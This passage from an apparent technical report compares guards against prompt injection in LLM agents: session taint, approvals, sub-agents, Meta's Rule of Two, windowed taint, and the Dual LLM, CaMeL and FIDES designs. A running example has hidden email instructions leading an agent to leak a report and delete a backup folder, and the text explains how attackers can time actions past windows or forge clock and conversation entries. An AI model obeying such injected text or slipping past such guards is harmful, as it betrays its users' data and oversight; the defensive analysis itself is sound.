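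AgentDojo probably understates label creep in long sessions because its tasks are short and usually end once the agent has read something and acted on it. An assistant that works through a whole day's tasks has many more actions left after its first untrusted read, and a single label restricts all of them. Kravchenko and colleagues chose not to use AgentDojo partly because of its short tasks. They also found that recent models resist its attack templates even without a defence.

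### Approving a call or endorsing data

The most direct way to continue in an untrusted session is to ask a person for approval. In APPA, an approval covers one call with fixed arguments and leaves the session's label unchanged. The model cannot reuse it for a different recipient, and the next call to a sink needs a new approval.

People are the weak point in this arrangement. Kolluri and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which frequent prompts lead users to approve actions without thinking, and Microsoft likewise writes that routine approval "erodes vigilance". In the example trace, the first prompt would be for e10, which the user would rightly approve. The next prompt, for e11, would differ only in the recipient.

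The deletion at e12 is even harder to judge. The prompt would show a folder the user recognises but nothing about the email that led the agent to delete it. Microsoft suggests that approval dialogs highlight where untrusted data came from. Under session taint, the guard could list the external email and the web page, but it couldn't determine which one led to the deletion. Kolluri and colleagues add that designers must stop attackers from manipulating the information in the dialog. They suggest building the dialog around the guard's labels, which an attacker can't change.

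Prudentia, the agent that Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, can instead ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data before the model reads it. If the user does, the context label stays T. In their example, a harmless email contains ten to-do items that each require a consequential call, so one endorsement replaces ten approvals.

A mistaken endorsement, however, is riskier than a mistaken approval, because it leaves every later sink open to the attacker instead of releasing a single call. The user also has to judge the whole email, including parts that may not be visible. The email at e2 carries hidden instructions, so someone who views it in an ordinary mail window could endorse it without seeing them.

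Prudentia has no equivalent for secret data. Kolluri and colleagues reason that whether to disclose something depends heavily on the situation, so the agent asks about each disclosure separately.

### Starting a fresh session

A new session starts with an empty context, so it can have the label T again. For example, after the guard blocked e10, the user could open a new session and ask the agent to send the finished report to Ana. The model's input would no longer include the email.

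This is safe only if nothing else carries the email's influence across. The old session edited the report after reading the email, so if the new session treats the file as trusted local data, it also trusts any text the attacker influenced. The same happens if the old agent writes the new agent's instructions or saves notes for it. It is safer for the user or fixed code to write the opening request, and for the guard to keep the untrusted label on any file the old session changed. But then reading the report would taint the new session too, and the user would still have to check and approve the message to Ana.

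Starting a fresh session also doesn't help when a task needs both untrusted text and a privileged action. For example, an agent has to read a stranger's email to reply to it sensibly.

### Giving the reading to a sub-agent

The main agent can instead hand the reading to a sub-agent with a separate context. APPA does this with a child branch, a temporary copy of the conversation in which the agent can read untrusted data. The child starts with its parent's label. If it always started with an unrestricted label, an agent could remove the restrictions on secret data by passing the data to a child.

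Under session taint, when a sub-agent reads untrusted content, only its own label changes. If the agent then discards the sub-agent, the main session keeps its label. If the sub-agent returns a free-text summary, the main session's new label is the join of its old label and the summary's, so the main session becomes untrusted, just as if it had read the content itself.

A restricted result can avoid this. In one of Kravchenko and colleagues' examples, a support agent needs information from a public issue tracker. Before the child opens the page, the parent defines a form with three fields: a ticket number, a severity level and a component, the last two chosen from set lists. The child can return only these values, so no sentence from the page reaches the parent. An attacker might still get the child to choose a false value, for instance by making a minor fault appear critical. APPA therefore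 keeps the result untrusted unless the people deploying it have explicitly decided to trust results of that form. Discarding a child doesn't undo actions it has already taken, such as sending a message.

Child branches raised the full system's completion rate from 56.5% to 88% of runs in Kravchenko and colleagues' tests with GPT-5.6 Luna on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 multistep office scenarios. Without remedy plans, which give the agent permitted ways to resolve a blocked call, the rate was 35.0%. No attacks succeeded in any version, so the gains came from recovering after a block and not from weaker protection. The scenarios are designed to test how an agent copes with accumulating restrictions, so the gains would probably be smaller on short tasks like AgentDojo's.

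### Compacting the conversation

When a conversation becomes too long for the model's context window, many agents replace the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. The original email then disappears from the history. A guard that recalculates the context label from what remains might wrongly label the session trusted again, because it processes only trusted messages and the agent's own summary.

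After compaction, the summary has to keep the label U, even if it happens to contain nothing from the email. The model wrote it with the email in its context, and an instruction can survive in different words. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) apply a similar rule to agents' long-term memory and keep free-form summaries out of the trusted part.

If fixed code rewinds the conversation by removing the untrusted message and everything after it, only the history from before the read remains, and the label T is correct for that history. The agent loses the work it did after the read, and the guard still has to account for any files the agent changed during that work.

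### The Agents Rule of Two

A guard can reduce false blocks by combining the trust label with a secrecy label. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant that runs in a terminal, has an experimental setting that updates a single context label after each tool result and attaches it to every tool call. In Microsoft's example, a policy blocks public posts once the session contains both an untrusted public issue and data from a private repository. Work that stays within public repositories, or within private ones, can continue without approval. The feature enforces policies only for selected tools on GitHub's own server.

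Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a coarser rule that developers can apply when they design an agent. It is meant to hold until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change state or communicate externally.

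If a task needs all three without a new session, the agent must not act autonomously. It needs human approval or some other reliable check.

Meta gives the example of an email assistant. The developer could remove A by limiting the assistant to mail from trusted senders, or remove B by running it in a test environment with no sensitive data. To restrict C, the developer could let the assistant write only to trusted recipients, or have a person check each draft. An agent may also change configuration during a session, for instance by searching the web first and then permanently switching off external communication before it opens internal systems.

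The session in the example trace has all three properties because the agent reads a stranger's email, works with the user's files, and can send and delete. If the developer restricted C with a list of trusted recipients that included Ana, the guard would allow e10 and stop e11. The deletion at e12 also changes state, so it would need confirmation. For this session, the rule gives a better result than session taint, but it relies on trusting the recipient, so an attacker who had influenced the report's contents could still mislead Ana.

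Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning, and that the rule does not address less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in the agent's answer. Simon Willison raised a more basic objection in *New prompt injection papers* (November 2025). The diagram that accompanied the rule marked every combination of two properties as "Safe", according to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Willison argued that the combination of A and C is not safe, because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without access to anything private.

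The deletion at e12 illustrates his point, since it destroys data without revealing any. The rule would cover this deletion if the backup folder counted as a sensitive system, because the agent would then have property B as well. This is a fair reading of Meta's wording, and Meta's own example of an agent with only A and C runs in a restrictive sandbox. But it makes the rule depend on each developer recognising in advance everything an attacker might want to damage. Session taint blocks e12 whether or not anyone has classified the folder as sensitive, provided the guard treats deletion as a sink.

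## Marking only a recent window of events or time

Under session taint, one harmless web search can restrict an agent for the rest of the session. Windowed taint lifts the restriction once a set number of events or amount of time has passed since the untrusted read. This reduces false blocks in long sessions, but it lets through any attack that takes effect after the window closes, and attackers can influence when their attacks take effect.

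### Four ways to close a window

A window can close at the end of a conversational turn, meaning one message from the user and everything the agent does in response. *Taint-Triggered Turn-Scoped Tool Downgrade with Attachment-to-Execution Provenance Audit* (Assuncao, 2026) describes a guard that works this way for agents that accept documents and images as attachments. When a turn includes a new untrusted attachment, the guard disables the tools that run commands or write, edit or generate files, whatever the user's role. The agent can still read files and view images. The guard restores the disabled tools on the next turn that has no new attachment.

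The attachment's text stays in the conversation after the tools return. Assuncao's guard wraps that text in a notice that it is data, not instructions, and restores the notice whenever the application reloads the history, so that compaction cannot remove it. But the notice only lowers the chance that the model will follow instructions in the text, for the reasons David C gives about labelled prompts. The guard also stores the attachment's identifier with every tool call, including denied ones, so an investigator can trace a changed file back to the document that may have caused the change.

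Turns vary greatly in length. A user might ask for a summary of a contract in one message and for changes to some project files in the next. The second message would make the writing tools available while the contract was still in the model's context. The example trace is a single long turn. If the turn rule also covered emails and web pages, it would block e10, e11 and e12, just as session taint does, but it would allow all three if the user typed "go ahead" after e9.

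A guard can also count events and block a sink if any of the last N was an untrusted read. Existing policy languages can express short look-backs, but their designers seem to use them for other purposes. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard that checks each tool call against a written policy. Its PREVIOUS operator checks the preceding relevant event, which amounts to a window of one. A policy can limit "relevant" to events about the same customer, conversation or resource, so the operator can find the last time the agent looked at a particular order, however many unrelated events came in between.

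LEANGUARD's operators can also use a time limit. In one of its policies, a sensitive action needs a user confirmation from the last ten minutes. The confirmation works once, for one exact action, and only while the underlying records stay the same.

This time limit applies to a permission, whereas a taint window limits how long a restriction lasts. A permission that expires too early makes the user confirm again, but the guard may let an attack run if a taint label expires too early.

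Finally, a restriction can last until a named event. ActPlane, the guard that Zheng and colleagues built into the operating system, can stop an agent from saving a software change with "git commit" until the project's tests have passed. Of the 64 projects they examined, 81% had at least one rule that depended on the order of events or the flow of data between them. But 95% of these rules depended on details of the project or the task, such as which command runs the tests. A fixed list of events that lift restrictions would therefore suit few projects.

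### The rules in temporal logic

Temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, makes these rules easier to compare. *Reelay* (2026), a framework for checking such statements as events arrive, defines two useful operators. "Once p" is true if p has held at some point up to now. "p since q" is true if q held at some point and p has held continuously from then until now.

Let u mean that an event is an untrusted read, and let c mean that an event clears the restriction. The guard blocks a sink under these conditions:

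- **Session taint:** once u.
- **Windowed taint:** once u, looking only at the last N events or minutes.
- **Taint until a named event:** (not c) since u.

How well the third rule works depends on the choice of c. Passing the tests is a suitable closing event for the rule about saving code, because that rule exists to make sure the code passes. For taint, c has to remove the attacker's influence, and few events do that. If a designer used the user's approval of any call as c, the guard in the example trace would ask about e10, the user would rightly approve it, and the guard would then allow e11 and e12 without asking.

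### Why designers use windows

One argument for windows is that a guard has limited memory. The limit matters for rules that track many separate items, such as every file an agent has read and every copy it has made, but much less for a single taint label. Session taint needs one bit, and windowed taint needs only the time or event number of the latest untrusted read.

Galletta (2026), in *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF*, shows that permanent memory is practical even inside an operating system's kernel, where programs face strict limits. The policy language has an operator called "happened", which stays true forever once its condition has been met. If a process reads a private login key and then connects to another machine, one example policy stops it from starting another program, however long it waits between these steps.

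A stronger reason to use windows is that they reduce false blocks. In *VIGIL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain that anyone building a monitor must choose how much of a run it should take into account. The wrong choice can block harmless runs or miss violations that emerge only over several actions. VIGIL checks each call against the whole recorded run so far. On 152 labelled agent runs, it detected 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. These were violations of written specifications for agent skills, not of a taint rule, but the results show that a guard can use the full history without constant false alarms.

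Windows also have a long history in security monitoring. A typical rule raises an alert after many failed logins within five minutes. The short interval is part of the evidence, since twenty failures suggest password guessing if they occur within a minute, but a forgetful user if they are spread over a year. An untrusted email, however, does not become more trustworthy with age. Galletta's language also includes counts over a sliding window, but its guarantees assume that attackers do not try to evade known policies, which a guard against prompt injection cannot assume.

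The closest precedent for expiring taint is tag decay in MORSE, a 2020 system by Hossain, Sheikhi and Sekar that detects and reconstructs attacks from operating-system logs. MORSE puts tags, much like taint labels, on programs and files. If every program that read suspicious data kept its tag at full strength, the tags would spread across much of the machine. MORSE therefore weakens the tag on an otherwise sound program over time, on the assumption that malicious input that exploits a bug usually does so soon after the program reads it.

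This is a reasonable assumption for much ordinary software. A web server handles a request and then discards it, and text in the request can take control only if the server has a bug. An agent's model, however, processes the same email again on every pass, and it is built to follow instructions in text. Mistakes also have different consequences. If a tag fades too early in MORSE, analysts may lose one alert and still find the attack through another, whereas if a guard's label expires too early, the agent may delete a folder before anyone notices.

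### The example trace with different windows

In the example trace, the latest untrusted read before the three sink calls is the harmless web page at e4. It lies six events before e10, seven before e11 and eight before e12. The guard's decisions therefore depend on N as follows:

| Window (previous N events) | e10: report to Ana | e11: report to the attacker | e12: folder deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
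| N = 5 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| N = 6 | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| N = 7 | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| N = 8 or more | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

A window of five events allows both attacks. A window of six is worse, because it still allows both attacks and also blocks the one legitimate call. With a window of eight, the guard makes the same decisions as session taint.

No value of N handles all three calls correctly. Until the agent makes another untrusted read, the window can only go from blocking to allowing, so a legitimate call that comes before an attack is always at least as likely to be blocked as the attack. The rule works well only when the attack comes soon after the read and the legitimate work comes later.

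The table also makes the window look better than it is. The guard blocks the attacks because the agent read a web page at e4, but that page had nothing to do with them. If the agent had read a trusted local file at e4 instead, the latest untrusted read would have been the email at e2. A window of eight would then have blocked the report to Ana and allowed both attacks. The guard would have needed a window of ten to stop the deletion.

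If a designer tried to fix this by restarting the window whenever the agent produced something derived from untrusted data, such as the summary at e3, the guard would behave like session taint. Under the join rule, every response the model gives after e2 is untrusted because the email is still in its context, so each response would restart the window and it would never close. A window can close only if the guard ignores some of the data derived from the original read.

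### The trade-off in numbers

A hypothetical model shows how window length affects both kinds of error. Suppose each event after the agent reads an attacker's text has a one in ten chance of being the harmful action. The harmful action then comes ten events after the reading on average, and a window of N events misses it with probability 0.9^N.

Suppose each event is an untrusted read with probability q and a window lasts N events. If the session has lasted at least N events, the chance that a legitimate action falls inside a window is 1 − (1 − q)^N. This is the label creep formula with window length in place of session length, so the false-block rate stops rising once the session is longer than the window.

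| Window (N) | Attacks missed | Legitimate actions blocked, q = 0.2 | Legitimate actions blocked, q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 67% | 5% |
| 10 | 35% | 89% | 10% |
| 20 | 12% | 99% | 18% |
| 50 | under 1% | over 99% | 39% |

None of the window lengths in the table works well for an agent that reads outside content often (q = 0.2). A window of five events blocks two thirds of legitimate actions and still misses more than half of the attacks. A window of 20 misses far fewer attacks but blocks almost all legitimate actions.

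Windows look better for an agent that works for a long time and rarely reads outside content. At q = 0.01, a 20-event window blocks 18% of legitimate actions at any point in the session, while session taint would block 87% by the 200th event.

The figures in the column of missed attacks apply when the attacker's text is the only untrusted content the agent reads. If the agent also reads harmless untrusted content at a rate of 0.2 reads per event, some of those reads will fall inside the window by chance, and a window of five will miss 19% of attacks instead of 59%. The guard would stop some attacks because of unrelated content, as with the web page at e4.

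### Why these figures give no security bound

The 59% and 12% miss rates are for attacks with random timing, and the guard could miss real attacks more often. The attacker can influence when the harmful action comes by writing the text that leads to it. Many tasks also delay the action without any planning by the attacker, because their privileged actions come last. The guard misses every attack that takes effect after the window closes, unless another untrusted read has reopened the window.

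Each type of window can be made to expire in a different way. An event window runs out after enough harmless steps, such as the local file reads at e5–e9, and a clock window runs out if the steps are slow. A turn is harder to end because that normally takes a message from the user, but the user may send one for innocent reasons.

Delay can work against the attacker, because the text may have less effect on the model as other material builds up, compaction may drop it, or the user may end the session. A window could therefore stop some careless attacks. But Nasr and colleagues found that a defence that works against attackers who ignore it may fail against attackers who take it into account. A test of windowed taint would therefore need attackers who know the length of the window.

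### What a proof about a temporal rule establishes

Sankar and colleagues prove that, for every possible history, LEANGUARD's decision matches the formal meaning of the policy, including any time windows in it. They wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check. If a policy sets a window of five events, the guard will apply that window correctly, but the proof cannot show that five events are enough. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not catch errors or omissions in the policy.

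Their experiments do not test the length of a taint window either. On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, the guard reduced the success rate of direct prompt injection from 57.9% to 5.9% and that of indirect injection from 22.3% to 3.8%. However, the policy let the agents read but not write, so the share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In all 289 attacks that still succeeded, the guard had allowed no call that changed anything, and the harm was in the text of the agent's response. The improvement therefore reflects the lack of write permission and provides little evidence about timing.

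A second test, on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, is more relevant to temporal rules in general. Five models carried out at least 33 calls that the policy forbids without a guard, and none with LEANGUARD. When the guard explained each refusal to the model, task success was 70.9%, compared with 72.7% without the guard, a difference that could be due to chance. About a quarter of the 1,702 blocked calls broke a rule about earlier events, often because the agent acted before identifying the customer or reading the relevant record. These rules check whether a required step has happened and don't determine when it becomes safe to forget an untrusted read.

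*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses labels that do not expire with time. Tether runs each shell command in a disposable copy of the file system, observes what it does, and keeps the changes only if the policy allows them. It stores a label for each file and a separate label for the agent's context. In the paper's main example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential list of servers over it, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, however many steps separate the copy from the second upload.

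Sistla and colleagues use Lean to prove properties of their policy for runs of any length, including that an agent that has observed sensitive, secret or untrusted data can never afterwards gain administrator rights. Windowed taint cannot guarantee this, because an agent could read an untrusted file, carry out N harmless steps and then request the rights after the read has left the window. This weakness would show up in a proof about whole runs but not in a proof that the guard evaluates its window correctly.

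Other policy languages for agents check recorded events instead of keeping labels on files. One is Dogwood, which Amazon Web Services released in August 2026. It extends the company's access-control language Cedar with rules about what an agent has already done, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026). Sistla and colleagues describe Dogwood as using a time-limited log of events, which lets it follow data through only a fixed number of copies. They are a rival team and could not run Dogwood on their own benchmarks. If they are right, Dogwood's tracking is limited by the number of copies as well as by time, and an agent can escape it by copying data more times than the limit allows.

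Tether's results are also relevant to the claim that lasting labels make an agent unusable. In replays of recorded coding sessions, it blocked all 344 attack runs that it could model and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). Seventeen of those 74 involved commands, such as a search through every folder, that open secret files whether or not the agent needs them. Labels on individual files probably helped keep the rate of wrongful stops low, because copying a file does not change the label of the agent's context.

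The result does not cover prompt injection, because the attack runs came from agents that had been given a harmful side task. Sistla and colleagues also refined their policy using runs from the benchmarks, which may make it look more accurate than it would be on new tasks. Depending on the benchmark, 22–28% of the runs required an understanding of content that no guard of this kind has.

### When a label can safely expire

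An "untrusted" label can safely expire only when neither the untrusted content nor anything derived from it can still affect the agent, and the passage of time does not guarantee this.

The most obvious problem is that any window shorter than the session can close while the email from e2 is still in the context. The model still receives that email at e12, just as it did at e3.

Some agents keep only the most recent messages, say the last 50, and a designer might set the labelling window to the same length. The email would then leave the context at about the time its label expired. But responses the model wrote while the email was present would remain for longer and shape later responses, so the email could still influence the agent after its text was gone. A summary made during compaction causes the same problem, and may stay in the context for the rest of the session.

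Untrusted content can also leave the context and influence the agent later. Coding agents can keep notes that outlast a session, resume old sessions and run tasks on a schedule. If an agent reads an attacker's email and then schedules a task for the next morning, the task may run in a new session long after the window has closed, and none of that session's recent events would look untrusted. The guard can prevent this by treating the creation of a scheduled task as a sink, or by storing the label with the task.

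If the agent has changed nothing elsewhere, some events do meet the condition, such as rewinding the conversation to before the read or discarding a sub-agent that has returned nothing. Similarly, when the agent deletes a file, Tether clears the file's label because the content is gone, but keeps the context's label because the agent may already have read the file.

In these cases the guard can clear the label at once, and a waiting period adds no safety. If the guard cannot tell whether the content still has an influence, it has no basis for choosing a waiting period. A window is therefore best seen as a bet that old content will probably not matter, which may be acceptable when the possible harm is small and easy to reverse.

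### The guard's own clock

A time-based window has to last as long as its designer intended. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that all three accepted a time returned by a tool. If a guard also took the time from a tool, anyone who controlled that tool could close the window early. The guard needs its own clock, outside the model and its tools, preferably one that measures elapsed time and is unaffected by changes to the date.

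Counts of events and turns need the same protection. The three agents also loaded a forged entry in a saved conversation as though the user had written it. A guard that counted turns from the saved conversation could mistake the forged entry for a new message and restore the agent's tools. The guard should keep its own record of reads, turns and times somewhere the agent cannot write.

Even with a reliable clock, a time window can give the wrong result if the agent stops working. Suppose a user closes their laptop just after the agent reads the attacker's email and reopens the laptop the next morning. A ten-minute window has expired, but the email is still the latest message in the agent's context.

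## Tracking derivation by keeping untrusted data away from the planning model

Session taint and windowed taint both leave the attacker's email in the planning model's context and differ only in how long the guard restricts the agent afterwards. A designer can instead keep the email's text out of that context and give the planning model names that stand for pieces of untrusted data. Ordinary code stores the data, moves it between tools and records where each piece came from. In the example trace, this lets the report go to Ana and stops both attacks. However, the agent struggles with tasks whose next step depends on what the untrusted text says.

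### How a planning model hides where data came from

When a planning model copies an address from an email it has read, it writes the address out again token by token. Its output doesn't show whether the address came from the email, the user's request or a guess, so the guard has to fall back on a taint label for the whole session.

When the planning model is kept away from untrusted data, code does the copying. The planning model specifies a message's recipient as "the value called address_1", and code looks up that value and its label. A second language model usually still has to read the text, for example to find the address in an email. The tracker can't follow data through this model either, so it labels the answer with the join of the input labels. But the inputs are one question and one email, not the whole conversation, so the untrusted label spreads only to the answer.

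### The Dual LLM pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed the first widely cited version of this design. It has a planning model with tools, which he calls the privileged LLM, and a quarantined model without tools, which he assumes may "go rogue" at any moment. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes data between them. If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the steps are:

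1. The planning model asks for the latest email and assigns it to a variable, $VAR1.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name.
3. The planning model asks for a summary of $VAR1.
4. The controller puts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2.
5. The planning model writes a reply that contains the name $VAR2, and the controller fills in the summary when it displays the reply.

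The planning model receives neither the email nor the summary. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of those categories and pass it to the planning model.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is harder to build and less pleasant to use than an ordinary assistant, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planning model removes the protection. An attacker could also target the user with a summary that persuades them to paste private data into the attacker's website. The controller would display that summary like any other.

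### CaMeL: a plan written as code

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) identifies a more basic flaw in the pattern and presents a system called CaMeL to fix it. Willison explains the flaw with the paper's example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A user asks an agent to send Bob a document he requested, and Bob's address is in a file of meeting notes. The planning model correctly has the quarantined model extract the address. But an attacker who can write in the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address. The agent then sends the document to the attacker, even though every step in its plan was correct.

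CaMeL keeps the two models and adds a record of how each value was derived. The planning model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. If the user asked the agent to send a report to an address given in an email, the plan might look like this:

```
mail = get_latest_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Where should the report go?", mail)
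send_mail(to=address, attachment=weekly_report)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program one operation at a time. It records that `address` depends on `mail`, and tags each value with its source and who may read it. These tags are called capabilities. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. The policy for sending mail might require a trusted recipient. If the address is on the user's list of known contacts, the message goes out. Otherwise, the interpreter can ask the user.

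The planning model finishes the program before any tool runs, so untrusted text can't add a step to it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this control-flow integrity, meaning that only trusted information, such as the user's request, determines the agent's plan. The plan can still contain branches, such as "if the invoice is overdue, send a reminder", and untrusted data can determine which branch runs. The paper calls this branch steering and does not count it as a violation, because the planning model wrote both branches in advance.

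Because the planning model writes the program in advance, it must also write code to process results it has not seen. An ordinary agent can call a tool and work out the format from the output, but CaMeL needs the format in the tool's description. Peters-Gill and colleagues added these formats to every tool they used, as in the original CaMeL evaluations.

The division also improves privacy, because the company that hosts the planning model never receives the user's emails or files. A smaller model can do the quarantined work, possibly on the user's own computer.

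### FIDES: variables with labels

In FIDES, the planning model chooses one step at a time, as in the ordinary agent loop, rather than fixing the plan in advance. FIDES hides only the data that would make the context less trusted. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label of each part, ℓ, with the context label, ℓ_σ. If ℓ ⋢ ℓ_σ, meaning the part would raise the context label, FIDES stores the part and its label in a new variable. The planning model receives the variable's name in place of the text.

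With an email, for example, the planning model might see the arrival time but only the name `#read_emails_0.body#` in place of the message body. The name identifies the tool and field the value came from, so the model can use the value sensibly without reading it.

When the planning model requests a tool call, the guard replaces each variable name with the stored value and its label, then checks the call against the policy. The call itself has the label of the context in which the model chose it, and each argument from a variable keeps the label stored with its value. A trusted call can therefore have an untrusted argument, which is impossible under the basic planner.

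If the planning model needs information about a hidden value, it can send a question to the quarantined model, and FIDES stores the answer in another variable. Alternatively, it can inspect the variable that holds the hidden value, which puts the content into the context and raises the context label. After inspecting an untrusted value, the agent is under session taint. Hiding other values with the same label then serves no purpose, because they would not raise the context label further.

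### Summarising three emails

Costa and colleagues illustrate the design with a request to summarise the three latest emails and send the summary to a named user on Slack. The basic planner reads the emails and writes the summary itself, so its request to send the message comes from an untrusted context and the guard blocks it. A planner with variables but no quarantined model has the same problem, because it has to inspect the emails to summarise them. FIDES completes the task as follows:

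| Step | What the planning model receives | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Read the three latest emails | The names of variables that hold the emails | Emails: U |
| Have the quarantined model summarise them | The name of a variable that holds the summary | Summary: U |
| Send the summary to the named user | Confirmation that the message was sent | Call: T; recipient: T; body: U |

Only trusted text led to the decision to send a message, and the recipient comes from the user's request. The message is therefore allowed under a policy that requires the call and the recipient to be trusted but accepts any message body.

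The recipient and the body need different rules because they allow different attacks. If an attacker who wrote one of the three emails could choose the recipient, they could receive a summary that also covers the other two, which may be private. Influencing the body only lets the attacker change what the intended person reads, though this can still do harm. For instance, one email might get the quarantined model to return an empty summary. A stricter policy could require a trusted body, but the agent could then never send anyone a summary of outside mail.

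### The example trace with separation

In the example trace, FIDES stores the external email at e2 in a variable. If the user wants a summary, the quarantined model writes it at e3, and FIDES stores that in a variable too. FIDES also stores the web page at e4 in a variable. The local files at e5–e9 are trusted, so the planning model reads them directly, and its context label is still T when it issues the call to send the report at e10. The call, the recipient and the report are all trusted, so the report goes to Ana.

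At e11 and e12, the planning model has never received the email's text, so the text cannot prompt it to send the report to a stranger or delete the backup folder. If the model used an address extracted from the email as a recipient, the guard would block the call because that argument would have the label U. But if the model decided to delete the folder through its own mistake, the guard would allow it because the call and the path would both have the label T.

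The result at e10 also depends on what the agent puts in the report. If the user asked it to include the email summary, the report would become untrusted. The guard would still let the agent send it to Ana under a policy that accepts an untrusted body. But if the agent reopened the file to edit it, FIDES would hide the contents from the planning model, including the user's own paragraphs if the whole file has one label.

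If the user instead asks the agent to send the report to the address given in the email, the planning model can request this without reading the email. It has the quarantined model extract the address, then passes the variable to the mail tool. The call is trusted, but the recipient has the label U, so the guard blocks it. This is a false block if the sender is a genuine customer, but if the attacker supplied the address, it prevents the leak that CaMeL's developers found in the Dual LLM pattern. The labels are the same in both cases, so the guard has to ask the user or compare the address with a trusted list. A list prevents the report from going to an unlisted address, but an attacker could still redirect it from one listed contact to another.

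### Yes-or-no answers

Some tasks require giving the planning model a little information about the hidden text. In another example from Costa and colleagues, the user asks the agent to check the three latest emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The planning model needs only the information that a request does or doesn't exist, not its wording.

FIDES can therefore require the quarantined model's answer to have a particular type. A technique called constrained decoding restricts which tokens the model can produce, so that a yes-or-no question can return only "true" or "false". FIDES adds the type to the label and orders types by how much information they can carry:

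bool ⊑ enum ⊑ string

An enum is a choice from a fixed list, and a string is free text. A Boolean, or yes-or-no answer, carries at most one bit, and an enum with k options carries at most log₂ k bits, or three bits for eight options. This is too little to contain an instruction, so a policy can endorse an untrusted Boolean for use in planning while still rejecting an untrusted string. In the meeting example, the planning model inspects the answer, then has the quarantined model extract the event details into a second variable. The planning model passes that variable to the calendar tool without seeing its contents.

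Even a one-bit answer can determine whether the agent takes an important action. In an AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to look up a hotel's reviews and book a room if the rating is above 4. Someone who can change the reviews might flip the answer and cause a booking, although they couldn't make the agent do anything the user had not mentioned. If the agent instead had to judge whether a transaction looked suspicious enough to change the account's password, that one bit would control the password change. A designer should endorse an answer only if the user could accept it being wrong in either direction.

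Ten yes-or-no answers can together select any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 outcomes, and a planning model that asked enough such questions could reconstruct a whole address. The type labels don't reflect how many answers the model has seen, because the join of two bool values is still bool. A guard that relies on the one-bit argument would need a separate limit on how many such answers the planning model may inspect.

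Later systems restrict answers in a similar way. *MAS-Guard* (2026) includes its own version of FIDES for comparison, in which the planning model can see only Booleans and choices from a list. Longer results stay hidden until the final delivery. In *SPA* (2026), the quarantined model has to fill in a fixed format. Some formats include an explicit way to report failure, so the model doesn't have to invent an answer when it can't find one.

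### Tasks that depend on the text

A fixed type doesn't help when the possible next steps are too varied to list. If a user asks an agent to complete everything due today in a to-do app, the planning model has to read the items before it can choose any tools. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if no single sequence of tool calls and final response would work for every version of the data. By their count, about 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks are data-dependent, compared with only 10% of the travel tasks and 5% of the workspace tasks.

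When a user asks an agent to act on text that may be untrusted, such as a to-do list, FIDES can inspect the text and accept the restrictions of session taint. CaMeL can't revise its plan according to what a tool returns, as Kolluri and colleagues point out, so it can handle only the branches that the planning model anticipated. The difficulty in both cases comes from the task itself. The guard can't distinguish an item the user wants done from one an attacker added, so someone has to endorse the list or approve the resulting actions.

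Even data that looks harmless, such as the length of a list, can affect the agent's next step. In one recorded run, a planner with variables but no quarantined model had to add Alice to the Slack channel with the fewest messages. Channel names and message text were hidden, but the planning model could still count the messages in each channel and pick the shortest list. Anyone able to post in those channels could therefore change the agent's choice without any of their text reaching the planning model. To cover this kind of control influence, the guard would need to label a list's length as well as its entries.

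### What explicit secrecy leaves out

Explicit secrecy, the formal guarantee for FIDES's labelled loop, has a similar gap for secret data. Let g be the combined effect of one fixed sequence of steps on stored data, and let d₁ and d₂ be two starting states with the same public data but possibly different secrets. Explicit secrecy requires that g(d₁) and g(d₂) also have the same public data, which means the steps must not copy anything secret into a public place.

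The definition doesn't compare different sequences. Suppose an agent reads a private medical result and sends a colleague the fixed message "Please call me" only if the result is positive. The message contains nothing from the file, and the sequences with and without it both satisfy the definition. But a colleague who knows the rule learns the result from whether the message arrives. Costa and colleagues also leave out side channels such as timing and network packet size, and their proof treats the language model as deterministic.

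### Wrong content in a permitted action

An untrusted body can be false, misleading or manipulative even when the guard has correctly allowed the call. In one AgentDojo attack, the attacker tries to get the agent to recommend a particular hotel to the user. Costa and colleagues did not count such cases as successful injections, but the recommendation can still mislead the user into booking a bad hotel.

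The text keeps its untrusted label, so an application could mark it on the screen or withhold it. A mark would be more informative than a warning based on session taint, which would apply to everything the agent wrote after the first untrusted read. The user still has to judge whether the marked text is true.

### AgentDojo results from 2025

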